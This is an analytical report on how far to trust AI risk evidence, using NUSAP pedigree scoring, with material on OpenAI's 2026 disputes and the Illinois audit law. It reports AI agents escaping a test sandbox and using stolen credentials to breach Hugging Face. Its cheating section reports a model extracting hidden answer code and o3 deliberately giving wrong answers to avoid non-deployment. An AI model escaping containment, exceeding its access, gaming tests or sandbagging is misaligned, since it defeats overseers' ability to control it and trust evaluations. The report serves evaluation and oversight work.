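Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 followed this pattern closely. In July, the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. Chan (2026) explains in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. How they escaped is a technical question, and OpenAI held logs of their actions that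 should be enough to settle much of it.

On 10 August, US Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI with questions about this and other incidents and asked it to release the logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August, pointing to a conference presentation, a blog post and independent assessments by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) called the reply "insufficient" because the logs were still missing. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy and safety groups separately asked the administration to open its own investigation with the help of independent auditors.

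OpenAI had disclosed some information, and Casar's letter used the company's own reply to argue that it had made serious security errors, including poor sandboxing. There can also be good reasons to withhold logs, since they might help attackers or expose a victim's systems. But the public then has to rely on someone else's account of what the logs contain, and much of the argument is about whose account is trustworthy enough.

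### What outside evaluators see

Under the usual arrangement, a developer invites selected organisations to test a model before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how, since GPT-4, the company has given outside teams early versions of its models to test with their own methods. For GPT-5, OpenAI supplemented its own evaluations with external assessments of long autonomous tasks, deception, the planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking, among other things.

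Evaluators with this access can check the product by testing what the model does, and their process is somewhat independent. They see much less of the company's own testing or its reasons for releasing the model. METR's work on the Hugging Face breach went further because OpenAI brought it in to investigate an incident inside the company. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

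That would be a large improvement on testing a finished model, but the company would still set the terms of access, including what its staff may tell the evaluators. Within three weeks of Altman's promise, this had become a public dispute.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni from its safety staff. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

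OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, broke company policy and lost its trust. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. But Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, notes that the company did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the incident. On 9 October, OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", Chan reports.

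The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had permission to use the account for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and, when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, reported it within minutes. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

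In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies published on 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press. They fear the company will use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to narrow outside auditors' access.

The two accounts conflict most directly over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says the researchers violated "clear policies". The researchers reply that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its internal policies "in real time". Both could be partly right, because a company may have clear general rules on sensitive information but no settled rule on what an employee can tell an investigator the company invited. Outsiders can't decide the matter without seeing the policies and the messages, and OpenAI has reason to keep both confidential.

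METR published its report before the dismissals, so the dismissals alone are not a reason to doubt its findings. They are more of a concern for the next investigation, because employees who are unsure which answers could end their careers will probably give fewer answers, and an evaluator may not notice what is missing. The researchers ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. That would be worth doing whichever account is correct, and an outside evaluator would do well to insist on it before starting work.

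### The Illinois audit

Developers can withdraw access that depends on their invitation whenever they choose. Illinois has made some access compulsory. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315), which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), no other US AI law had such a requirement in the summer of 2026.

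The audit covers compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks and public reporting, so it mainly examines process. Developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they set dangerous-capability thresholds and use assessments to decide whether to deploy a model. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with all of this, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor is entitled to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

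The audit covers the product less fully. An auditor can compare a published summary of test results with the documents behind it, but the act does not require anyone to rerun the tests. The act also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. To apply that rule, a court would have to ask whether a statement was true, not only whether it was fit for its purpose.

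As for persons, the act is stricter about auditors than about the developer's own testers. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The report must list the people involved and any conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has some reason to be lenient. Members of Congress have circulated a draft bill that would address part of this problem by having the federal government license and oversee auditing organisations.

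The public will see only part of the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. A dispute like the one over OpenAI's logs could therefore happen again, but an independent auditor would have had a right to see the relevant originals.

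The audit hardly examines purpose. The legislature has limited the subject to catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. This excludes harms that build up slowly across many small incidents. Within those limits, each developer sets its own thresholds. A company that set its threshold for dangerous help with weapons far too high could still pass the audit if it described the threshold honestly and kept to it.

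## How NUSAP and pedigree scores work

Even if an auditor confirms that a company reported a test score faithfully, readers may still not know how far to trust the score. Funtowicz and Ravetz prescribed a notation for such numbers called NUSAP, named after its five entries: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree.

### The five entries

The numeral and unit give the quantity, as in "3 °C". Each of the other entries expresses a different level of uncertainty.

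Spread expresses inexactness, or how widely the value might vary. It usually appears as an error range, and standard statistics deals with it well.

Assessment expresses how unreliable the number is. *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research* (Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1992) explains how this differs from spread with the example of a marksman whose sight is faulty. The shots land close together, so their spread is small, but they all miss the bullseye. Anyone can see the miss on a shooting range, but in policy research the target is usually out of sight, so people have to judge reliability from experience with the method.

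Pedigree expresses what Funtowicz and Ravetz, in *Indicators*, call the border with ignorance. It describes the state of the field that produced a number, because nobody can describe what they don't know. If forecasters relied on a rough computer model, for example, they probably had no established theory to use instead.

Their worked example is a forecast by the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, that the earth would warm by between 1.6 and 4.5 °C over about 40 years. In NUSAP it becomes:

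3 : °C, 2030 : ±50% : Low : (2, 2, 3, 1)

The spread of ±50% gives a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, close enough to the original. Each of the four pedigree scores is on a scale from 0 to 4. Theory gets 2 because the forecasters had a computational model but no effective theory behind it. Data gets 2 because the inputs were mostly calculated, not measured. Acceptance by peers gets 3 because critics had attacked the forecast's policy implications, not the figure. Consensus among colleagues gets 1 because the field was still "embryonic".

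The "Low" is a separate judgement of how useful the forecast is. Funtowicz and Ravetz thought the forecast would be a poor guide to policy even if it were less uncertain, because people knew so little about the possible remedies.

Costanza and colleagues instead fill in this entry with the average of the pedigree scores, which they call the grade. They gave the same forecast three scores of 2 out of 4, for a grade of 0.5. This method is easier to apply, but the grade describes only how the forecasters produced the number. Anyone who uses it still has to ask whether the number is good enough for the decision at hand.

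### A standard matrix

Scorers work from a pedigree matrix, a table that describes in words what each score means. van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, used one with four criteria for the inputs to a calculation. Slightly reworded, it runs:

| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
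| 4 | Exact measure of the quantity wanted | Direct measurements from a large sample | Best practice available | Checked against independent measurements of the same variable |
| 3 | Good fit | Direct measurements from a small sample | Reliable and commonly accepted | Checked against independent measurements of a closely related variable |
| 2 | Good correlation | Modelled or derived data | Acceptable, but with limited agreement on its reliability | Checked against measurements that are not independent |
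| 1 | Weak correlation | Educated guess or rule of thumb | Preliminary, with unknown reliability | Weak or indirect check |
| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | No check |

The proxy column rates how well the quantity measured represents the quantity of interest, such as when analysts use paint sales to estimate how much paint people apply. The columns are scored independently, so a large, careful survey can score 4 for empirical basis and 0 for proxy. Validation is the criterion most closely tied to truth, because a high score requires someone to have checked the number against an independent measurement.

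Other subjects need other criteria. For a model of the world's energy system, the same researchers added a fifth column for theoretical understanding. In *Indicators*, Funtowicz and Ravetz give a separate matrix for official statistics, in which a definition negotiated by the interested parties scores 4 and one based on science scores 3. Many statisticians would reverse that order. Choosing and ranking the descriptions is therefore a judgement, and scorers who do it after seeing the numbers could tilt the result.

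### The scoring procedure

The Dutch researchers began each interview by warning the expert about common errors such as overconfidence and anchoring (staying too close to the first figure that comes to mind). The expert then talked freely about the strengths and weaknesses of the knowledge behind each input before scoring it on one criterion at a time. The researchers asked for a probability distribution to represent the input's spread only after the scoring. This order is sensible because people who have just listed the flaws in a number are probably less likely to give it an implausibly narrow range.

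In its *Guidance on application*, the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL tells analysts to always ask for the reason behind a score and record it with the score. Without the reason, a later reader cannot tell whether a score of 1 for method reflects a known fault or the scorer's unfamiliarity with the technique.

The analysts also keep disagreements on record. For the energy model, 19 experts discussed each input in three groups, then wrote down their own scores. In a separate workshop on the assumptions behind environmental forecasts, van der Sluijs and colleagues did not ask for a consensus because they regarded disagreement as part of the uncertainty. PBL advises analysts to find out whether divided scores reflect competing schools of thought.

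A kite diagram can show the pedigree scores without averaging them. It has one axis for each criterion, with 0 at the centre. The experts' lowest scores enclose a green area, and their highest scores mark the outer edge of an amber band around it. A wide band means the experts disagreed.

The usual summary is a single figure called strength, which is the sum of the scores divided by the highest possible sum. With four criteria the highest possible sum is 16, so an input with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 1 has a strength of

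(3 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 16 = 7/16 ≈ 0.44

### The diagnostic diagram

A weak input may be harmless if it has little effect on the final result, so the diagnostic diagram plots each input's strength against its influence on that result.

Analysts can use a Monte Carlo analysis to measure how much each input influences the result of a simple calculation. A computer picks a value for every input from the distributions the experts gave, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The analysts then work out how much of the variation in the results comes from each input.

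If an input is weak but has almost no influence on the result, a guess will do. If it is strong and influential, its contribution to the uncertainty mainly reflects real variability in the world, which more research would not remove. An input that is weak and influential deserves attention first, because the result depends heavily on something that people know poorly but could perhaps find out.

The diagram is less reliable for very weak inputs, because analysts calculate an input's influence with the same model they are checking for faults. In the energy model, an input for nuclear fuel depletion had very low strength and moderate influence. Van der Sluijs and colleagues warn that such an input might turn out to be more influential if it were represented better. Analysts would do well to examine the weakest inputs even when they appear in a safe part of the diagram.

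### Solvent emissions from Dutch paint

The best-known demonstration of the method in this form concerns emissions of volatile organic compounds, the solvents that evaporate from paint. Dutch authorities monitored these emissions to track the progress of their reduction policies. *Uncertainty assessment of VOC emissions from paint in The Netherlands* (Van der Sluijs, Risbey and Ravetz, 2005) examined how they arrived at the annual figure.

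The calculation combined paint producers' sales statistics for five sectors with official import statistics. The import figures did not distinguish between types of paint, so the monitors had to assume an average solvent content and a division among the sectors. They also relied on experts' guesses about how much thinner people added. Experts on the emission data scored each input in interviews. Five of the inputs show the range of their scores:

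| Input | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of do-it-yourself paint | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Volume of imported paint | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Sales of ship paint | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Solvent content of imported paint | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thinner added to do-it-yourself paint | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

The Monte Carlo analysis put total emissions for 1998 at 52 kilotonnes, with 95% of the results within about 15% of that figure. According to *Spatio*, Shaddick and Zidek's supplement to their textbook on environmental epidemiology, the assumed solvent content of imported paint accounted for 82% of the uncertainty. They attribute about 32 kilotonnes to paint bought from national producers, which leaves roughly 19 for imports. If the assumed solvent content of imported paint were wrong by a quarter, the total would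 shift by up to about 5 kilotonnes.

Ranking the inputs by strength alone would have singled out the estimate of thinner in do-it-yourself paint, which was slightly weaker but had far less effect on the total. The low score for the solvent content also casts doubt on the 15% range, because its width depends mainly on the experts' opinion of how wrong this one assumption might be.

The Monte Carlo analysis would have singled out the solvent content of imported paint without any pedigree scores, but it would not have shown why that input was so uncertain. The solvent content might have varied greatly from year to year, however good the records were. The scores pointed instead to poor knowledge, which better data could correct.

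The interviews also revealed 5 disputable assumptions, 15 sources of error and 4 possible sources of bias from people's motives. The main practical result was to make the solvent in imported paint a research priority. Van der Sluijs and colleagues do not report a revised emission figure or a later change in the monitoring. The study is good evidence that NUSAP can locate a weakness, but it does not show that doing so improved a decision.

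### Averages and zeros

An input with scores of 4, 4, 4 and 0 has a fairly high strength of 12/16, or 0.75, even if the zero is for proxy. A zero for proxy means the researchers measured the wrong thing, so the number is useless for its purpose no matter how well they measured it.

In a milder case from the paint study, the sales figures for ship paint had a strength of 0.7, close to the 0.8 for do-it-yourself paint, even though nobody had validated the ship figures. Validation was the biggest difference between the two sets of figures, and a reader who saw only the strengths would miss it.

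One possible remedy is to use the lowest score instead of the average. Costanza and colleagues apply this weak-link rule when they multiply two numbers, giving the product the lower of the two grades. But within a single pedigree, the rule would give 0 to both the sales figures for ship paint and the guess about thinner in do-it-yourself paint, although the sales figures were clearly better. It is safer to publish all the scores, draw attention to any zero, and use the average only for rough sorting.

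Another, mathematical objection to the average is that pedigree scores are ordinal, so they rank descriptions without fixing the distance between them. The matrix does not imply that the step from a guess (1) to derived data (2) is as large as the step from a small sample (3) to a large one (4).

The spacing between levels can change which evidence scores higher. Suppose one number scores 4, 4, 1 and 1 and another scores 2, 2, 2 and 3. The first has the higher total, 10 to 9. Now suppose the step from 1 to 2 should count double, so that the five levels are worth 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5. The order of the descriptions is the same, but the second number now has the higher total, 13 to 12. A difference in strength this small therefore means very little.

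Costanza and colleagues accept part of this objection. They call the average a suggestive index, "not a measured quantity", and advise against using it in complex calculations. *RIVM/MNP Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication* (van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues, 2003), which covers NUSAP among other tools, similarly warns that rigid use of the guidance could create "a false sense of security".

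### Calculating with grades

Despite their own warning, Costanza and colleagues also proposed a way to calculate a result's grade from the grades of its inputs. When two numbers are added, the total's grade is the average of the two numbers' grades, weighted by the size of each number. When two independent methods give nearly the same answer, the grade rises by up to 50%, on the reasoning that the methods are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

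Costanza and colleagues tried these rules on an estimate of the economic value of Louisiana wetlands. Fishing, trapping, recreation and storm protection came to about $170 per acre a year, with a grade of 0.6. That left out what people would pay to keep the wetlands available for future use or simply to know that they exist. The original study had entered question marks for this part. Using studies of other areas, Costanza and colleagues put it at $500, give or take 50%, with pedigree scores of 1, 0 and 1 and a grade of 0.2. This brought the total to about $700, with a grade of 0.3.

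A second method, based on the solar energy that the wetlands capture, also gave $700, with a grade of 0.5. The researchers treated this match as corroboration and raised the grade of the combined estimate to 0.6, higher than either method's grade.

The match is weak support for such an increase. Without the added $500, the two methods would have given $170 and $700. Given its stated spread, the added figure could have been anything from $250 to $750, putting the total between about $420 and $920. With a range that wide, rough agreement with $700 was not very surprising. The arithmetic turned a figure close to a guess into evidence for the final estimate, which is the kind of false confidence that NUSAP should prevent.

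The exercise did have one clear benefit, since NUSAP let the researchers replace a question mark in the original table with a large value and show how poorly that value was known.

### Agreement between scorers

A pedigree score has limited use if another qualified person would have given a very different one. Experts at the energy-model workshop disagreed about strength, and Van der Sluijs and colleagues plotted that disagreement as error bars one standard deviation wide. For some inputs, one expert's low score changed the kite diagram so much that the researchers drew a second version without that score.

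The workshop experts discussed each input before scoring it, and the researchers hoped this would help them correct each other's blind spots. The discussion probably improved the scores, but it also makes them a poor test of agreement. In a stricter test, several people would score separately from the same documents, and their scores would be compared before any discussion.

Ambiguous wording is one source of disagreement. "Limited agreement on its reliability" could describe a technique that most specialists accept or one that most of them reject. The half points in the paint study suggest a related problem, since a score of 3.5 matches no description in the matrix. Written reasons let a reader see whether two scorers disagree about the evidence or only about the wording.

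### Calibration in life-cycle assessment

Researchers in life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal, have gone furthest in checking pedigree scores against data. Ecoinvent, a large database for this work, uses pedigree scores to calculate error ranges. *The application of the pedigree approach to the distributions foreseen in ecoinvent* (Muller, Lesage and colleagues, 2016) explains that the method starts with a basic uncertainty for each figure and adds more when the data are imperfect. Each pedigree score has a factor that determines how much to add.

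In the database's second version, those factors came from expert judgement, with no documented basis in data. In *Empirically based uncertainty factors for the pedigree matrix in ecoinvent*, Ciroth, Muller and colleagues (2016) set out to provide that basis. They collected data from many sources, including some outside ecoinvent to avoid testing the database against itself. For each of five criteria, they grouped the data by score, calculated each group's geometric standard deviation, a measure of proportional scatter, and compared it with that of the best-scoring group.

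As an invented example, suppose the best-scoring group has a geometric standard deviation of 1.2, so about two-thirds of its values lie within a factor of 1.2 of the typical one. If a lower-scoring group has a geometric standard deviation of 1.5, the candidate factor for the lower score is 1.5/1.2, or 1.25.

Ciroth and colleagues obtained factors for all five criteria and almost every score. They regard the factors as provisional and found a few score descriptions open to interpretation. Even so, their work partly answers the mathematical objection, because the distance between one score and the next now comes from data rather than from the numbering of the scale.

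The method measures scatter, however, so it can miss an error that a whole group shares. If every old measurement of an emission were too low by the same proportion, the old data would still agree with each other. Calibration also turns pedigree back into spread, although Funtowicz and Ravetz introduced pedigree to describe what spread leaves out. The method also needs many comparable data sets for each score, which researchers do not have for a number estimated only once.

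## Pedigree scores for three pieces of AI risk evidence

Ciroth and colleagues calibrated a pedigree matrix for life-cycle assessment against large collections of data. Nobody can do the same for AI risk, because most figures on it come from only one study each.

### A matrix for AI evidence

The four standard criteria need only small changes. Proxy covers how closely the task resembles the harm people are worried about. Empirical basis covers the sample and the baseline, such as the results of people working without AI. Method covers how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability, because a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless. Validation covers whether outsiders have repeated the result and whether it matches what happens outside the test.

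| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The harmful activity, or a safe equivalent of all of it | Large sample with a measured baseline | Best tools available, with ample time and attempts | Outsiders repeated it, and it agrees with real-world results |
| 3 | Most steps of the harmful activity | Small sample with a measured baseline | Serious effort by accepted methods | Outsiders repeated it, or it agrees with closely related real-world results |
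| 2 | Part of the activity, or a skill it clearly requires | Partly measured, partly estimated | Reasonable effort with known gaps | Outsiders rechecked the same data |
| 1 | A loosely related skill or opinion | Educated guesses | Little effort, or unknown | Weak or indirect support |
| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No discernible effort | No check |

The matrix and the scores that follow are this report's own illustration. No panel has agreed on them, and another scorer could reasonably change several scores by a point. The scores assume that a regulator is using the evidence in late 2026 to decide whether the newest models need stronger safeguards. The standard matrix doesn't make clear whether a number that failed a careful check should score high or low for validation, and this report scores it low.

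### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

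The researchers assigned 77 of them at random to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The five tasks were using a pipette accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless type of virus and measuring RNA. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

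The main outcome was completing the three central tasks, from growing cells to producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

AI made no statistically significant difference here, which is easy to misread as "no effect". The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The range is so wide because only nine people completed the sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they actually saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

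The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial, and it combines tasks as different as pipetting and virus production, but it is still probably a better guide to the size of the effect than comparing four people with five.

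The researchers had chosen models that did well on biology benchmarks, where leading models already outscored experts. In the laboratory, the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a beginner may not notice errors that an expert would catch. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the trial, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more confident that AI would have helped.

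The trial's biggest limitation is its age. It ended in August 2025, and participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic treats as able to give significant help with known biological weapons, came out more than a year later. People have also had more practice with AI since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

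The trial scores 2 for proxy. The participants did real laboratory work, but they did the steps separately and did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The models are also now old, and the trial would deserve a 3 for a decision about the models of summer 2025. It scores 3 for empirical basis because it had a measured control group but very few successes. It also scores 3 for method. The participants had every leading model without its safety classifiers, but they had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

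Validation scores 1 because the outside support is indirect. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier exercise by the research organisation RAND in which AI also made little difference to teams planning a biological attack. But those teams only produced plans, and they used even older models.

### METR's time horizon

A regulator may also want to know how much work a model can do without human help, since an AI that can carry out a long project alone could run a cyberattack or speed up AI research. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may itself finish a two-hour task in minutes.

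METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It defines the length of each task as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If it has no reliable human times for a task, it uses an estimate of the length. Each AI agent then attempts every task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

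METR fits a curve to those results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is more relevant to anyone who needs dependable work. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an illustrative β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

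In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at 11 hours and 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says not to take the specific number literally. The task suite had few very long tasks, and METR had only estimated how long many of those would take humans.

An analysis METR (2026) published the same month shows how fragile such an estimate can be. The suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better results lowered the estimate because the fitted curve no longer had to allow for odd failures on easy tasks and could fall more steeply. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon to 7 hours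 and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

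In an outside check of the data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, whereas METR's correction lowered them. But the doubling time, which measures how fast horizons are growing, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much better supported than any single model's horizon.

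In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR acknowledges that its measure covers only self-contained tasks with success criteria that a computer can check, and that its human testers know no more about the project than a new contractor would. Most real work is messier. METR has also found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it.

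Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November study of its own staff's use of agents. It puts the task length at which agents succeed half the time somewhere near two to four hours, well below METR's March estimate for an older model from another company.

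Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is far larger at 80% reliability. In Naam's comparison, the horizons that forecasters extrapolated from METR's are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The extrapolations rely on a separate index of AI capability, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Some may also come from employees giving agents tasks that nobody could complete. These possibilities make the size of the gap less convincing than its direction.

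By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, although the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

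The estimate for Opus 4.6 scores 2 for proxy, because long software tasks require skills that an autonomous attack or research project would also need, but are less messy than either. It scores 2 for empirical basis, because METR measured the length of most tasks but estimated many of the long ones. It scores 3 for method, because METR tunes its setup on a separate set of tasks, gives the model several attempts and has people review suspicious runs. It scores 2 for validation, because outsiders rechecked METR's data but did not rerun the tests, and the real-world figures came out lower.

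### Cheating and test detection

Validation is harder for AI models than for paint emissions, partly because a model can pass a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure, which researchers call a problem of construct validity. For example, benchmarks predicted that novices would get more help from models in the laboratory than they did. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

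METR found that the time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated attempts to exploit the tests. Counting them as successes would make the horizon partly a measure of skill at beating tests, while counting them as failures might understate what the model could have done honestly. Finding the exploit also took some ability, and that ability may be more informative than the task itself to a regulator worried about hacking.

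A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Models were better at spotting tests where the model acts as an agent than chat tests.

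A model may recognise a test when asked without acting on that knowledge. Stronger evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a study conducted with OpenAI and Apollo Research. It found that awareness of being tested made models less likely to misbehave covertly. In one scenario, OpenAI's o3 learned that a model that did too well on a chemistry test would not be deployed, and sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment for governments, concluded in February 2026 that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use.

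Repeating a test does little to solve this. If a model recognises the test, a second laboratory that runs it will get the same misleading result, and the evidence would wrongly score 3 for validation. Comparing test results with actual use is more informative. The problem probably affects METR's tasks more than the laboratory trial, because METR tests models as agents in an artificial environment, while the novices in the trial asked questions much like any student's.

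The matrix also has no column for independence. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR published it. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 that September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR signed off on the final text. Neither arrangement proves that anyone changed a finding, but a published pedigree should note both for readers. Funtowicz and Ravetz would cover them under their check on persons.

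### A survey on human extinction

People who want a number for the chance that AI will cause human extinction usually ask experts, because neither a laboratory trial nor a set of software tasks can measure it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports one of the largest such surveys. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them took part, a response rate of about 15%.

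Survey respondents answered different versions of a question about extinction, assigned at random. In the general version, about 1,300 people estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16%. Among people whose version specified that the cause would be humans' inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10% and the mean was 19%.

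That pattern is inconsistent as a set of probabilities, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than all the ways together. The extra detail probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A third version, limited to the next 100 years, had a median of 5%, the same as with no time limit.

Answers about timing were even more sensitive to wording. The respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question asked about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

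With a 15% response rate, the people who replied may also differ from those who did not. Researchers who worry about AI might be more likely to answer, or those who find such questions silly might be. Nobody can tell from the answers alone which effect is larger.

Experts may also be unreliable at this sort of prediction. Before the novice trial, specialists and successful forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. They were predicting the results of a well-defined experiment only weeks or months away, yet the actual rate was about half the predicted figure without AI and about a fifth of it with AI.

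As evidence on the chance of extinction, the survey scores 1 for proxy because it measures opinion, and nobody has shown that AI researchers' opinions on this track the real risk. It scores 1 for empirical basis because the answers, however numerous, are at best educated guesses. It scores 2 for method, which here means drawing out considered judgements. Varying the wording counts in its favour, but respondents had little chance to reflect or to hear opposing arguments. It scores 0 for validation.

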